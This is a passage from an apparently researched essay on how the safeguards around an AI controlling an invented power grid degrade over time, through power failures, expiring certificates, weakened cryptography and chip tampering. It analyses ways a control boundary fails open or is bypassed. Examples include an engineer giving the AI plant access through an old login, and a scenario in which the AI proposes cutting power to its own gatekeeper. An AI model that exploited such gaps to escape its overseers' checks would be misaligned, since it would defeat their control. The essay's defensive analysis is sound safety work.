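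Shutting down is not always safe, either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so they want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car, or whatever else the AI controls, to a safe state.

### Proving only that recovery is possible

The gatekeeper's check that the backup controller could still recover after each command follows a design called the Simplex architecture. In the original version, engineers must prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which can be difficult for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021).

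In their design, the advanced controller proposes one command at each step, and the backup controller adds further commands meant to keep the system safe afterwards. A decision module checks the whole plan against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, the system carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system follows the previously stored plan. The same induction as for the gatekeeper shows that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that the first stored plan is safe and the module accepts only safe plans.

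This greatly shortens the period over which anyone has to verify the advanced controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the minimum at two steps ahead.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of fifteen F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided when neural networks were supposed to prevent collisions. With the decision module in charge, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, six inches more than the required 1,500 feet. That margin is enough only when the model is exact. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that a related design stayed safe in simulation but needed extra safety margins on physical equipment, because the model left out some of the equipment's dynamics.

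The check needs to cover only a few steps ahead because every stored plan must be what Mehmood and colleagues call "permanently safe", meaning that the system stays safe while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command for ever. A car can meet this condition by pulling over and stopping. The first stored plan for the aircraft is to fly in circles for ever, but the sixteen variables that describe each aircraft do not include its fuel. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling as a way to give people time to intervene.

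This design removes the need to prove what the large AI will do next year, but the company still has to maintain the server, the model and the fallback. A car's fallback can be to park, but shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, so the grid's backup controller has to keep matching supply to demand. That takes fuel, working plants and people to run them.

The backup also sits idle most of the time, so its faults can stay hidden. Suppose faults appear at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the gatekeeper needs the backup once every two years. If the company tests the backup yearly, it should expect to need it and find it broken about once every 40 years. Monthly tests reduce that to about once every 480 years.

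## What happens to a boundary when the power fails

A single power cut can disable the gatekeeper, the runtime monitor and the relay stations at the same time. What happens next depends partly on whether each barrier is passive, like a wall, or active, like a burglar alarm.

It also depends on whether a neglected barrier fails closed, blocking the AI, or fails open. (Electricians use the words the other way round, since a closed switch lets current flow.) The invented grid has parts of every kind:

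| | Fails closed | Fails open |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | The missing cable between the AI and the switches. Neglect doesn't build one. | The steel case around the server. If it rusts through, a thief can take the keys and sign whatever the AI proposes. |
| **Active** | The gatekeeper's signing program. Without power it signs nothing, and plants ignore unsigned commands. | The runtime monitor. Without power it raises no alarm, and signed commands keep flowing. |

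Engineers can move a part from one column to the other. For example, if the monitor sends an "all well" signal every second and the gatekeeper signs only while it receives that signal, the AI stops when the monitor fails. But then even a minor fault in the monitor, such as a loose wire, can stop the AI.

### Why correcting errors takes energy

Moving a part from the active row to the passive one is harder, and physics rules it out for any part that keeps correcting errors. For example, stray particles occasionally flip bits in the server's memory. Error-correcting memory uses extra check bits to work out which bit has flipped, then flips it back. To do this, it makes a short record of where the error was, which it has to erase before the next check or it will run out of space.

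Wiping has a minimum price, known as Landauer's bound. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the memory into one, and the disorder that leaves the memory must reappear in the surroundings as heat. At room temperature the heat per bit is at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026) applies the same accounting to quantum computers. There the minimum depends on how unpredictable the error record is, so a record that nearly always reads "no error" costs very little to wipe. *The Preservation Tradeoff* (2026) makes the general case that keeping any system reliable against thermal noise takes a continual flow of energy. A battery inside the boundary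 can supply it for a while, but a finite store runs out.

Landauer's bound is extremely low, though. A server that erased 10¹⁵ bits a second would have to give off only about 3 microwatts of heat, while a real server draws hundreds of watts, roughly a hundred million times as much. Real erasure releases far more heat than the bound, as Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*. The need for accuracy explains a little of the gap. At the error rate of ordinary memory chips, about one failure in 10²² writes, *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) puts the minimum at 66 k_BT, about 95 times Landauer's figure. Even that would come to less than a milliwatt for this server. Landauer's bound therefore shows that no engineer can reduce the gatekeeper's need for power to zero, but it doesn't help in deciding how much battery capacity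 to buy.

### A gatekeeper that runs on the grid it guards

The gatekeeper's server draws its power from the grid that its AI controls. On an ordinary day this circular dependence does no harm, because the gatekeeper has the power to release commands that keep the grid up, and the grid keeps powering the gatekeeper.

The same reasoning applies when the power is out. If the grid is down and the batteries are flat, the gatekeeper cannot sign the commands that would restart the power plants, so both the grid and the gatekeeper stay off. "Everything on" and "everything off" are both self-sustaining, and the region can only get from off to on with outside help. In the invented grid, that help has to come from the backup controller, which can act without signatures and therefore needs a power supply independent of the grid.

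The specification limits the load on each line and keeps the frequency close to 50 hertz, but it also needs to protect the server's power supply, and it doesn't. The AI could propose switching off the only line that feeds the gatekeeper's building. If every other line would stay within its limit, the proof is valid and the gatekeeper signs the order, which cuts off its own power. The company can fix this by adding a rule that no command may cut power to the boundary's own equipment, but that rule wouldn't stop a storm from cutting it.

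### A week-long blackout

Suppose a storm brings down two power lines at 5 p.m. on a Monday, a third overloads, and the whole region loses power within a minute.

A7 fails first, because the ranges in the world model describe a working grid. The monitor detects the mismatch and the backup controller takes over. A3 may fail seconds later. The backup controller has its own battery, but if the plants holding spare generation have also tripped off, it has no spare generation to use until someone restarts them.

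Suppose the relay stations on the data network have four hours of battery. At nine o'clock they shut down and A2 fails. The gatekeeper's server has eight hours of battery, so A1 holds until one in the morning, but the last four hours are almost useless because the server can neither receive measurements nor deliver a signature. A company that spent its whole battery budget on the server would have wasted much of it.

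When the power fails, batteries would run the server until a diesel generator starts. A generator with three days of fuel would then keep the server running while people travel to the site. After three days, a tanker would have to refuel it, which requires a depot with working pumps and a passable road.

Most of the other assumptions still hold, because a storm does not replace chips or bribe people. The worrying one is A12, that plants obey only signed commands or the backup controller. Suppose the AI runs in a data centre two regions away that still has power. By Wednesday the hospitals are short of fuel, and an engineer at a gas plant remembers the contractor's old remote login. The AI could probably restart the grid faster than tired people coordinating by telephone. Although the hardware failed closed on Monday night, the engineer, trying to help, uses that login to give the AI access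 to the plant.

### Thirty days on diesel at Zaporizhzhia

Real backup systems have had to last much longer than a week. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, is on the front line of the war and has been under Russian control since March 2022. Its last external power line stopped supplying power at 16:56 on 23 September 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia relying on diesel generators after losing off-site power*. All six reactors had been off for three years, but their fuel still gives off heat, so pumps have to keep cooling it.

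The diesel generators started automatically. About a week later, eight were running, nine were on standby and three were in maintenance, according to UN News in *Ukraine* (2025), and staff rotated them so that none ran continuously. At that point the plant had fuel for more than ten days, and in July it had reported enough for twenty, but the outage lasted thirty days.

Nobody could have predicted the 30-day outage at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant from the plant's own record. It was the tenth complete loss of external power since the invasion, and World Nuclear News' *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after 30 days* describes the earlier ones as lasting hours. The ninth lasted four hours, so the tenth was 180 times as long. An engineer who sizes a generator's fuel tank from past outages is assuming that the next one will last about as long.

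The plant reportedly had the technicians and spare parts to restore external power, but fighting kept them away from the line. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called the repair "a question of political will", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA Director General considers restoration of external power supply to Zaporizhia NPP*.

The IAEA spent weeks negotiating ceasefire zones on both sides of the Dnipro river. Specialists then cleared mines, and technicians replaced cables, insulators and a broken tower arm, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP*.

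The plant has lost external power many times since. An 18-day outage in August and September 2026 ran the diesel so low that Grossi spoke of a possible station blackout, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The 28th loss began on 25 November 2026. Staff switched off the site heating and two of the four running generators to save fuel, and a ninth local ceasefire let technicians reconnect the plant on 5 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

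This case strongly supports the upkeep argument, because the electricity supply depended on two armies agreeing to stop shooting so that repairs could be made. But the backup worked, and radiation stayed at normal levels throughout the thirty days. A system that depends on outsiders can still endure for a good while if someone has paid for enough backup, which here meant twenty generators.

A reactor that has been shut down is more like the equipment an AI controls than the AI itself. Its fuel can still melt if cooling stops, whereas a computer that is off does nothing. A power grid or chemical plant also remains dangerous after its controller stops working, so blocking every command does not make it safe.

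### Backup power as the cause of the failure

On 26 September 2025, three days into the Zaporizhzhia outage, a backup battery set fire to South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon. Contractors were moving ageing lithium-ion batteries away from the servers as a precaution when one overheated at about 8:20 p.m. (Uptime Institute, *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*, 2025). Gas extinguishers had no effect, and firefighters limited their use of water to avoid ruining the computers (The Asia Business Daily, *Financial Services Restored*). The fire burned for almost 22 hours (ESS News, *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’*).

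The fire at a South Korean government data centre directly damaged 96 of its 647 systems, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*, but hundreds of services went offline. Nearly four weeks later, about 450 of 709 affected services were back, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). The accident happened during sensible maintenance and isn't evidence of how an AI behaves. The recovery time is relevant here because a gatekeeper in that building might have been out of action for a month, and few operators plan for a month without their main system.

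A power failure at a Google data centre in London on 20 October 2026 resembles the grid example more closely. The site had two main power feeds, but staff had disconnected feed B for repairs after a routine generator test found problems. When an underground cable fault cut feed A, the site had about five minutes of battery left. An automatic controller should have started the diesel generators in that time, but its voltage sensors sat on the far side of feed B's open breaker, where the line was still live, so it never sent the start signal. Google Cloud (2026) found that the backup controller ran identical logic. The same false reading blocked staff when they tried to switch supplies remotely.

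Staff restored power from a standby supply about an hour after the fault, but the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. Demand redirected from the dead site also overloaded neighbouring sites. The controller was programmed on the assumption that voltage on a feed means power in the building, which was true until somebody opened a breaker for a repair. A proof that assumed closed breakers would have been valid, but it would not have helped anyone that morning because a breaker was open.

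A brief power fault can cause a long outage. On 15 July 2026 the voltage at a data centre in the Netherlands dipped for three milliseconds. One backup unit failed, a cooling controller dropped out, and construction work had taken the spare cooling system out of use. The hall heated up to 44°C, engineers switched off the machines they could still reach, and customers faced disruption for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026).

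### When failing closed is enough

Those engineers chose to fail closed, and it was the right choice, because customers lost service for only a day and the company avoided heat damage to its hardware. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can make the same choice in advance. If an AI always stops when it loses power, a blackout costs money but nobody gets hurt. This seems to be a complete answer for an AI that suggests drug molecules or looks for errors in tax returns, since that work can wait a week.

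Protection is less complete when the AI has power and the boundary does not. This is realistic, since the London failure cut power to only one of the region's three zones. An AI in a neighbouring zone could have kept running while its gatekeeper had no power. Whether that matters depends on where the block is. In the invented grid, the boundary would hold, because a plant that receives no signature does nothing, however much electricity the AI has. An emergency stop that works by sending the AI a message would fail open, because a server without power can't send one. Permission to act should therefore lapse unless the gatekeeper renews it.

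Signatures protect only the equipment that checks them. If the same AI can also send email or rent computers over the internet, and the company relies on a monitor to watch those channels, a blackout at the monitor leaves them open.

The harder problem is that people come to depend on the AI. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the London outage affected banks, courts and hospitals, none of which would call a data centre that has shut down a safe state. In the AI's first year, the grid company can switch to the backup controller and only pay more for electricity. Suppose that over the next ten years the AI finds ways to carry 15% more power on the same lines. New factories connect because of the extra capacity, and the company retires the operators who remember how to run the grid without the AI. The backup controller works as well as before, but it can no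 longer serve everybody, so stopping the AI now means rationing electricity.

In the earlier inequality, hᵢ, the harm that follows when an assumption fails, has grown even though the boundary has not changed. As that harm grows, so does the pressure to bypass a gatekeeper that has stopped working, and the engineer with the old remote login has more reason each year to use it.

The company can prevent this by refusing to connect more load than the backup controller can carry, and by running the grid on the backup controller for a day each month. The monthly run would also expose hidden faults in the controller and keep the operators in practice. But the company would have to leave most of the extra 15% unsold, and that extra 15% was a large part of the reason for buying the AI.

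## Why cryptographic safeguards weaken with time

A gatekeeper with reliable power can go on signing commands for decades, but its signatures protect the grid only while nobody else can produce them. That depends on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and showing who sent them. Over the years, somebody may copy the keys or learn how to break the signature method, even though the method itself hasn't changed.

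An AI boundary uses cryptography for several purposes. Plants check a signature on every command, and the gatekeeper's server checks one on every software update. The server's chip signs an attestation, a statement of the server's hardware and running software, so that a distant regulator can tell the verified program from a copy with the checks removed. Encryption keeps the AI's weights secret so that a thief can't run the AI elsewhere without a gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro would also like to use signatures to certify the physical state that sensors report.

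Theoretical cryptography has been held up as the model for proofs about secure hardware, since it defines attackers precisely and proves what they can't do. But those proofs are usually conditional. A typical one shows that anybody who could forge a signature quickly could also solve some mathematical problem quickly. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard because many capable people have tried to solve it and failed. That is good evidence, but it would be overturned if somebody succeeded.

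### Keys that leak or wear out

A thief who copies the gatekeeper's secret key leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. NIST, the American standards institute, therefore advises organisations to give each key a cryptoperiod, a fixed span during which they may use it. NIST suggests one to three years for a secret signing key. The company replaces the key when that period ends, even if it doesn't suspect a theft.

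Replacing keys regularly limits the harm from undetected theft, much as periodic testing limits the harm from hidden faults. If thefts happen at a rate of λ per year and the company replaces the key every τ years, a thief holds a working key about λτ/2 of the time. With a theft rate of 2% a year, that is about 1% of the time with yearly replacement and less than 0.1% with monthly replacement.

Each replacement is also an opportunity for theft, because people have to generate and install the new key. Suppose one replacement in a thousand leaks the new key, and the thief can use it until it is replaced. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the share of time a thief holds a working key, however often the company changes keys. Once the company replaces keys monthly, it gains more by making each replacement safer than by replacing keys more often. Neither helps much against an employee who copied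 the last key and will install the next one.

Keys can also wear out through use. Some common encryption methods mix a fresh random number into every message, and they become unsafe if the same number turns up twice under one key. With 96-bit random numbers, the probability of a repeat after q messages is about

$$P(\text{repeat}) \approx \frac{q^2}{2^{97}}$$

For the best-known method of this kind, NIST limits each key to 2³² messages, or about 4.3 billion, which keeps the probability near 1 in 9 billion. A control room that received 1,000 meter readings a second under a single key would reach the limit in about 50 days.

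Some signature methods have an even stricter limit, because each key can make only a set number of signatures, fixed when the key is created. Stern (2026) lists two such methods, for signing software and firmware, among the algorithms that America's National Security Agency (NSA) approves. They suit a manufacturer that signs a few updates a year, but a gatekeeper that signed one command a second would use up a million-signature key in about twelve days.

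### Certificates that expire

A plant that checks a command must verify that the public key it uses belongs to the gatekeeper. A body the plant already trusts can confirm this by signing a certificate, which carries an expiry date to limit how long a stolen key is useful.

Certificates expire on known dates, but someone still has to replace them on every machine in time. Secure Boot, a safeguard on most Windows computers, blocks untrusted code at startup. The first of its original certificates, issued in 2011, expired on 24 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that most computers receive new certificates automatically, but some also need a firmware update.

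A computer that misses the change still starts and runs normally. However, it can no longer install Secure Boot updates, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted. One of the expiring keys authorises changes to the lists of trusted and banned software, so the computer still blocks software on its old banned list but fails open against threats discovered later.

Websites fail closed when their certificates expire, meaning that browsers show a warning instead of the page. Browser makers and certificate issuers agreed in 2025 to shorten the life of web certificates. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Renewing by hand every six weeks is impractical for most organisations, so the change encourages them to automate renewal.

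If the grid company gave 47-day certificates to 5,000 plants and substations, it would have to renew about 106 a day. If one renewal in every 10,000 failed, a site would stop accepting the gatekeeper's commands about once every three months. This would mostly be a nuisance, because the backup controller can take over a single site. A spare server that has spent three years in a warehouse is a worse problem. All its certificates may have expired, including the one it needs to check the update containing new ones. Somebody then has to bring it a new certificate, just as somebody has to restart a dead grid from outside.

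### Algorithms that weaken

Cryptographers measure a method's strength by the number of steps in the best known attack, usually written as a power of two. An attack of 2¹²⁸ steps is far beyond any computer. The number of steps for a given method can only fall, because published attacks stay known.

AI has begun to speed up this weakening. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026, including one on HAWK, a signature method that nobody had deployed but that was a candidate to become a NIST standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore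 the intended strength, but HAWK's small keys were much of its appeal. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptographer's blog, predicts that HAWK will very likely not become a standard.

The other attack is on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it does not break full AES, which has ten rounds of scrambling instead of seven. It also requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

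Several other results of 2026 concern methods that few people use. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that AI agents found eight published designs that fail at their stated settings or claims. Each failure lay in how the designers had used a hard mathematical problem, rather than in the problem itself. The Chinese company MiniMax published AI-assisted attacks on experimental methods (TechNode, *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code*, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, describes a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks whose makers concluded that language models can increasingly do this work.

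None of these attacks would let anyone forge the grid's commands, but they do affect how far a company can treat a method's age as evidence of its security. In a week, an AI model found an attack on HAWK that two years of human review had missed. AES has been reviewed for a quarter of a century, and the same model made only slight progress against a weakened version of it.

### What a quantum computer would need

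A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families behind most signatures in use. It would run Shor's algorithm, which solves the mathematical problems on which both families rely. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, says no such computer is yet known to exist, but one is possible in the coming decade.

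Researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption. The usual target is RSA-2048, which requires the attacker to factor a 617-digit number. In 2021 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone hardware units that serve as a quantum computer's bits. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million with similar hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) went below 100,000 by assuming connections between distant qubits, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) went lower still by using cat qubits, which suffer almost entirely from one kind of error.

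| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which show a twentyfold fall in four years without any change in the hardware. The last two rows don't mean that the machine is hundreds of times closer than it was in 2021. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a small machine with demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. The cat-qubit figure assumes that one of the two basic kinds of error never happens, and it rises to about 45,000 under less favourable assumptions.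 Work on the calculation itself also continues. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) uses a language model to help cut the number of the calculation's most resource-intensive basic operations.

In 2024 NIST published three post-quantum standards for replacement methods, which should withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on an encryption key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA also makes signatures, but its security depends on hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. Its signatures are slower to make and much larger than those of ML-DSA, but OMB recommends it as a fallback because a discovery that weakened the lattice methods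 would not affect it.

### Assumptions that turn out false

In October 2026, an AI system overturned two assumptions that computer scientists had trusted for decades. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had failed to lower either exponent, so they assumed nobody could, and inferred from this that many other problems were hard.

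*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

Deployed encryption needs a problem that takes an attacker astronomically longer to solve than it takes an honest user. A problem that anyone can solve in n² steps is much too easy, so deployed encryption does not depend on these two hypotheses. Even for a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, before counting any overheads.

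The history of the discovery is more worrying than the speedup. The algorithm adapts a method from 1982 that used an identity from 1981, so both had been in print for over forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The long record of failed attempts was weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed. The hypotheses also failed together, because earlier researchers had proved that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for the others. Cryptographic methods that rest on the same hard problem can likewise fail together, so using ML-KEM for secrets and ML-DSA for signatures does not spread the risk much.

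Two months later, the public learned that AI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that is in use. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, then confirmed that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

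The companies have not named the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack needs only an ordinary computer. If he is right, those curves are at risk even before quantum computers can break them.

If the grid company signs its commands with such a curve, its assumption that nobody could forge a signature became doubtful at some point in 2026, even though none of its chips, keys or staff had changed. The runtime monitor had no fault to detect. The company could learn of the danger only from the people who discovered it. They chose to tell the American government first and everyone else later, but an attacker would have kept the discovery secret in order to use it.

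Anthropic and OpenAI reply that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. This is a persuasive case for doing the research. It also means that someone may have known about a weakness before the date it became public.

Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes four papers on lattices that Anthropic released on 30 November. One gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack the post-quantum methods ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice methods. AI can therefore add to the evidence for a hardness assumption as well as disprove the assumption.

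### How long the protection has to last

Somebody can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later, once the encryption method has been broken. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives this risk as a reason to migrate to new methods. Suppose the grid company sends its AI's weights between two data centres, which use an elliptic curve to agree on the encryption key. If a thief records the transfer, the company can't protect that recording by switching to ML-KEM the next morning, and the thief can read the weights once somebody breaks the elliptic-curve method.

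Signatures are different because learning to forge the gatekeeper's signature in 2036 would not change the commands that plants obeyed in 2026. The company needs the signing method to stay secure only while somebody still relies on the signature. That may be a few seconds for a command, but a signed record of what the gatekeeper approved must stay reliable for as long as a court might want it. The company can sign old records again with a newer method before the old one breaks.

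The American timetable gives secrets priority for this reason. OMB tells federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030, to post-quantum signatures in 2031, and everything else by 2035. NIST's 2024 draft transition plan would discourage RSA-2048 and methods of similar strength after 2030 and forbid RSA and elliptic curves after 2035. New purchases for national security systems have a 2027 deadline, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

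Since December's disclosures, some of these dates look late. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate issuers' keys on one common 256-bit curve in March 2027, as BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years for which people need a secret to stay secret, or for which they will rely on a signature. Let y be the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until somebody can break the method. There is trouble if

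$$x + y > z$$

The two periods are added together because people keep using the old method until the migration ends, and anything they protect with it on the last day must still stay protected for x years.

A chip with a signing key fixed in its hardware does badly on this test. Suppose the chip in the gatekeeper's server signs attestations with a factory-installed elliptic-curve key, and no update can change the key or the signing method. A post-quantum version is four years away, and the company will keep buying the old chip until then. Each chip serves for twelve years, so the last old one will retire in 2042, sixteen years from now. If somebody breaks the curve in ten years, another machine will be able to pass itself off as the verified server for the remaining six.

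The company could retire every old chip by 2036, but it would have to scrap the newest after six years instead of twelve. It could also buy chips whose signing method can be replaced by an update. If the company can move all of these chips to a new method within a year, and then immediately stops accepting old signatures, x is close to zero and y is one. The company is then safe as long as the break is more than a year away.

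Nobody knows z. If the company guesses that the chance of a break is 3% a year, the fixed chips face a 39% chance of one during the sixteen years, and the replaceable chips face a 3% chance during their one year of migration. The guess may be badly wrong, but the replaceable chips face less risk at any constant rate. If z is already zero, neither kind of chip can be trusted to report on itself, and somebody has to inspect the server in person.

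### Secrets that faster computers can't break

Some cryptographic methods, called information-theoretic, don't depend on any problem being hard to solve. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message is perfectly secret if the sender combines it with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length, because the encrypted text could equally have come from any message of that length. Neither quantum computers nor clever AI weaken these methods.

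A similar method protects commands against forgery. The gatekeeper and a substation share a secret list of random numbers. For each command, the gatekeeper uses up one number to compute a short tag, which the substation checks. With 128-bit numbers, an attacker's chance of forging the tag on a short command is less than 1 in 10³⁶, however powerful the attacker's computer is. At one command a second, this uses up about 500 megabytes of numbers a year, so a one-terabyte drive could hold enough for nearly 2,000 years.

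The drives are hard to distribute securely. Someone has to generate the numbers with good randomness, carry a drive to each of 5,000 sites and stop anyone from copying it on the way or afterwards. Because both ends hold the same numbers, a thief who copies a substation's drive can forge commands to that substation, and a regulator cannot tell which end wrote a disputed message. The method does little to protect the AI's weights, because the key would be as large as the weights and the company would have to hide it just as carefully.

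Even so, this partly answers the objection that nobody can quantify the risk of a broken signature method. The company would be replacing that risk with the risk of a dishonest courier or a burgled substation, and companies have records that can help estimate the risk of burglary.

### Splitting a key and refreshing the pieces

A company can also avoid keeping its secret key in one place. In secret sharing, which Adi Shamir proposed in 1979, several machines each hold a share of the key, and recovering it requires a minimum number of shares. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three machines should be able to recover it. The company draws a line that starts at 42 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 5. The shares are the next three values, 47, 52 and 57. Any two of them determine the line and therefore its starting value, which is the key. Real systems do this with remainders after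 division by a large prime, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

The machines can refresh their shares without changing the key. They jointly choose a second random line that starts at zero, say with the values 3, 6 and 9, and add these values to their old shares. The new shares are 50, 58 and 66, and the line through them still starts at 42. A thief who stole the first machine's old share, 47, and later steals the second machine's new one, 58, gets a line that starts at 36, which is the wrong key.

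To recover the key, the thief now has to steal enough shares between two refreshes. Suppose five machines each hold a share, any three shares are enough to recover the key, and each share has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. Over ten years without refreshing, the chance that a thief collects three is about 4.6%. With monthly refreshing, it is about 1 in 180,000. This protection requires the machines to be running each month and to delete their old shares, and a software flaw common to all five would undo most of the benefit. If somebody breaks the signature method itself, splitting the key doesn't help, because a forger no longer needs the key.

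### Replaceable algorithms

The defence against a broken method is being ready to replace it, which engineers call cryptographic agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this agility as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. OMB asks agencies to keep the choice of method in a settings file instead of building it into the program, and to track automatically where they use each method. Systems that can't support the new methods get priority for replacement.

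The company can also require two signatures on every command, one from an elliptic curve and one from ML-DSA. A plant carries out a command only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both methods. If somebody breaks one, the company can schedule its replacement while the other still holds, instead of dealing with a sudden failure. OMB calls such hybrids a resource-intensive stopgap because the extra complexity brings its own risks. A hybrid still seems reasonable for a gatekeeper whose failure could overload power lines, at least if the two methods rest on unrelated mathematical problems.

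Cryptographic agility, the ability to switch methods, creates a new target because an attacker who can change the settings can choose a weak method. Devices therefore have to refuse retired methods, and they should accept a change only if it has a valid signature. The signature also depends on a cryptographic method, and an attacker who breaks that method can control which others the device uses.

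This regress has to stop at something the company can't easily replace. A hash-based signature is a sensible choice because its security depends on little more than nobody being able to find a file that matches a given fingerprint. The company could build the public half of such a key into each device, keep the secret half offline, and use the key only to authorise changes of method. The key can safely produce only a limited number of signatures, but this hardly matters if it is used once every few years.

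## How hardware safeguards on AI chips age

A public key built into a device protects it only if the device checks signatures against that key. A chip does the checking, so anyone who can alter the chip or read the secrets inside it can bypass the protection without breaking the cryptography. Engineers have therefore proposed safeguards for AI chips. Some already ship in commercial products, while others exist only as designs.

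### What each safeguard does

Secure boot lets a chip run firmware, its low-level control program, only after checking that the maker signed it. Rollback protection adds a stored minimum version number, so nobody can reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw.

A remote verifier checks a chip's attestation by looking up the public key that matches the chip's factory-installed secret key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that the chip's maker typically supplies the list of public keys. Nvidia lets sites without an internet connection check against a local copy, but an old copy won't show which keys the maker has since withdrawn.

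An enclosure protects the chip from physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle, and a tamper-responding one also erases keys or disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne think evidence is enough for promises about past use, because an operator who opened thousands of enclosures probably couldn't hide it. Promises about future use also need the response, because without it a government that no longer minded being caught could break the seals and keep using the chips.

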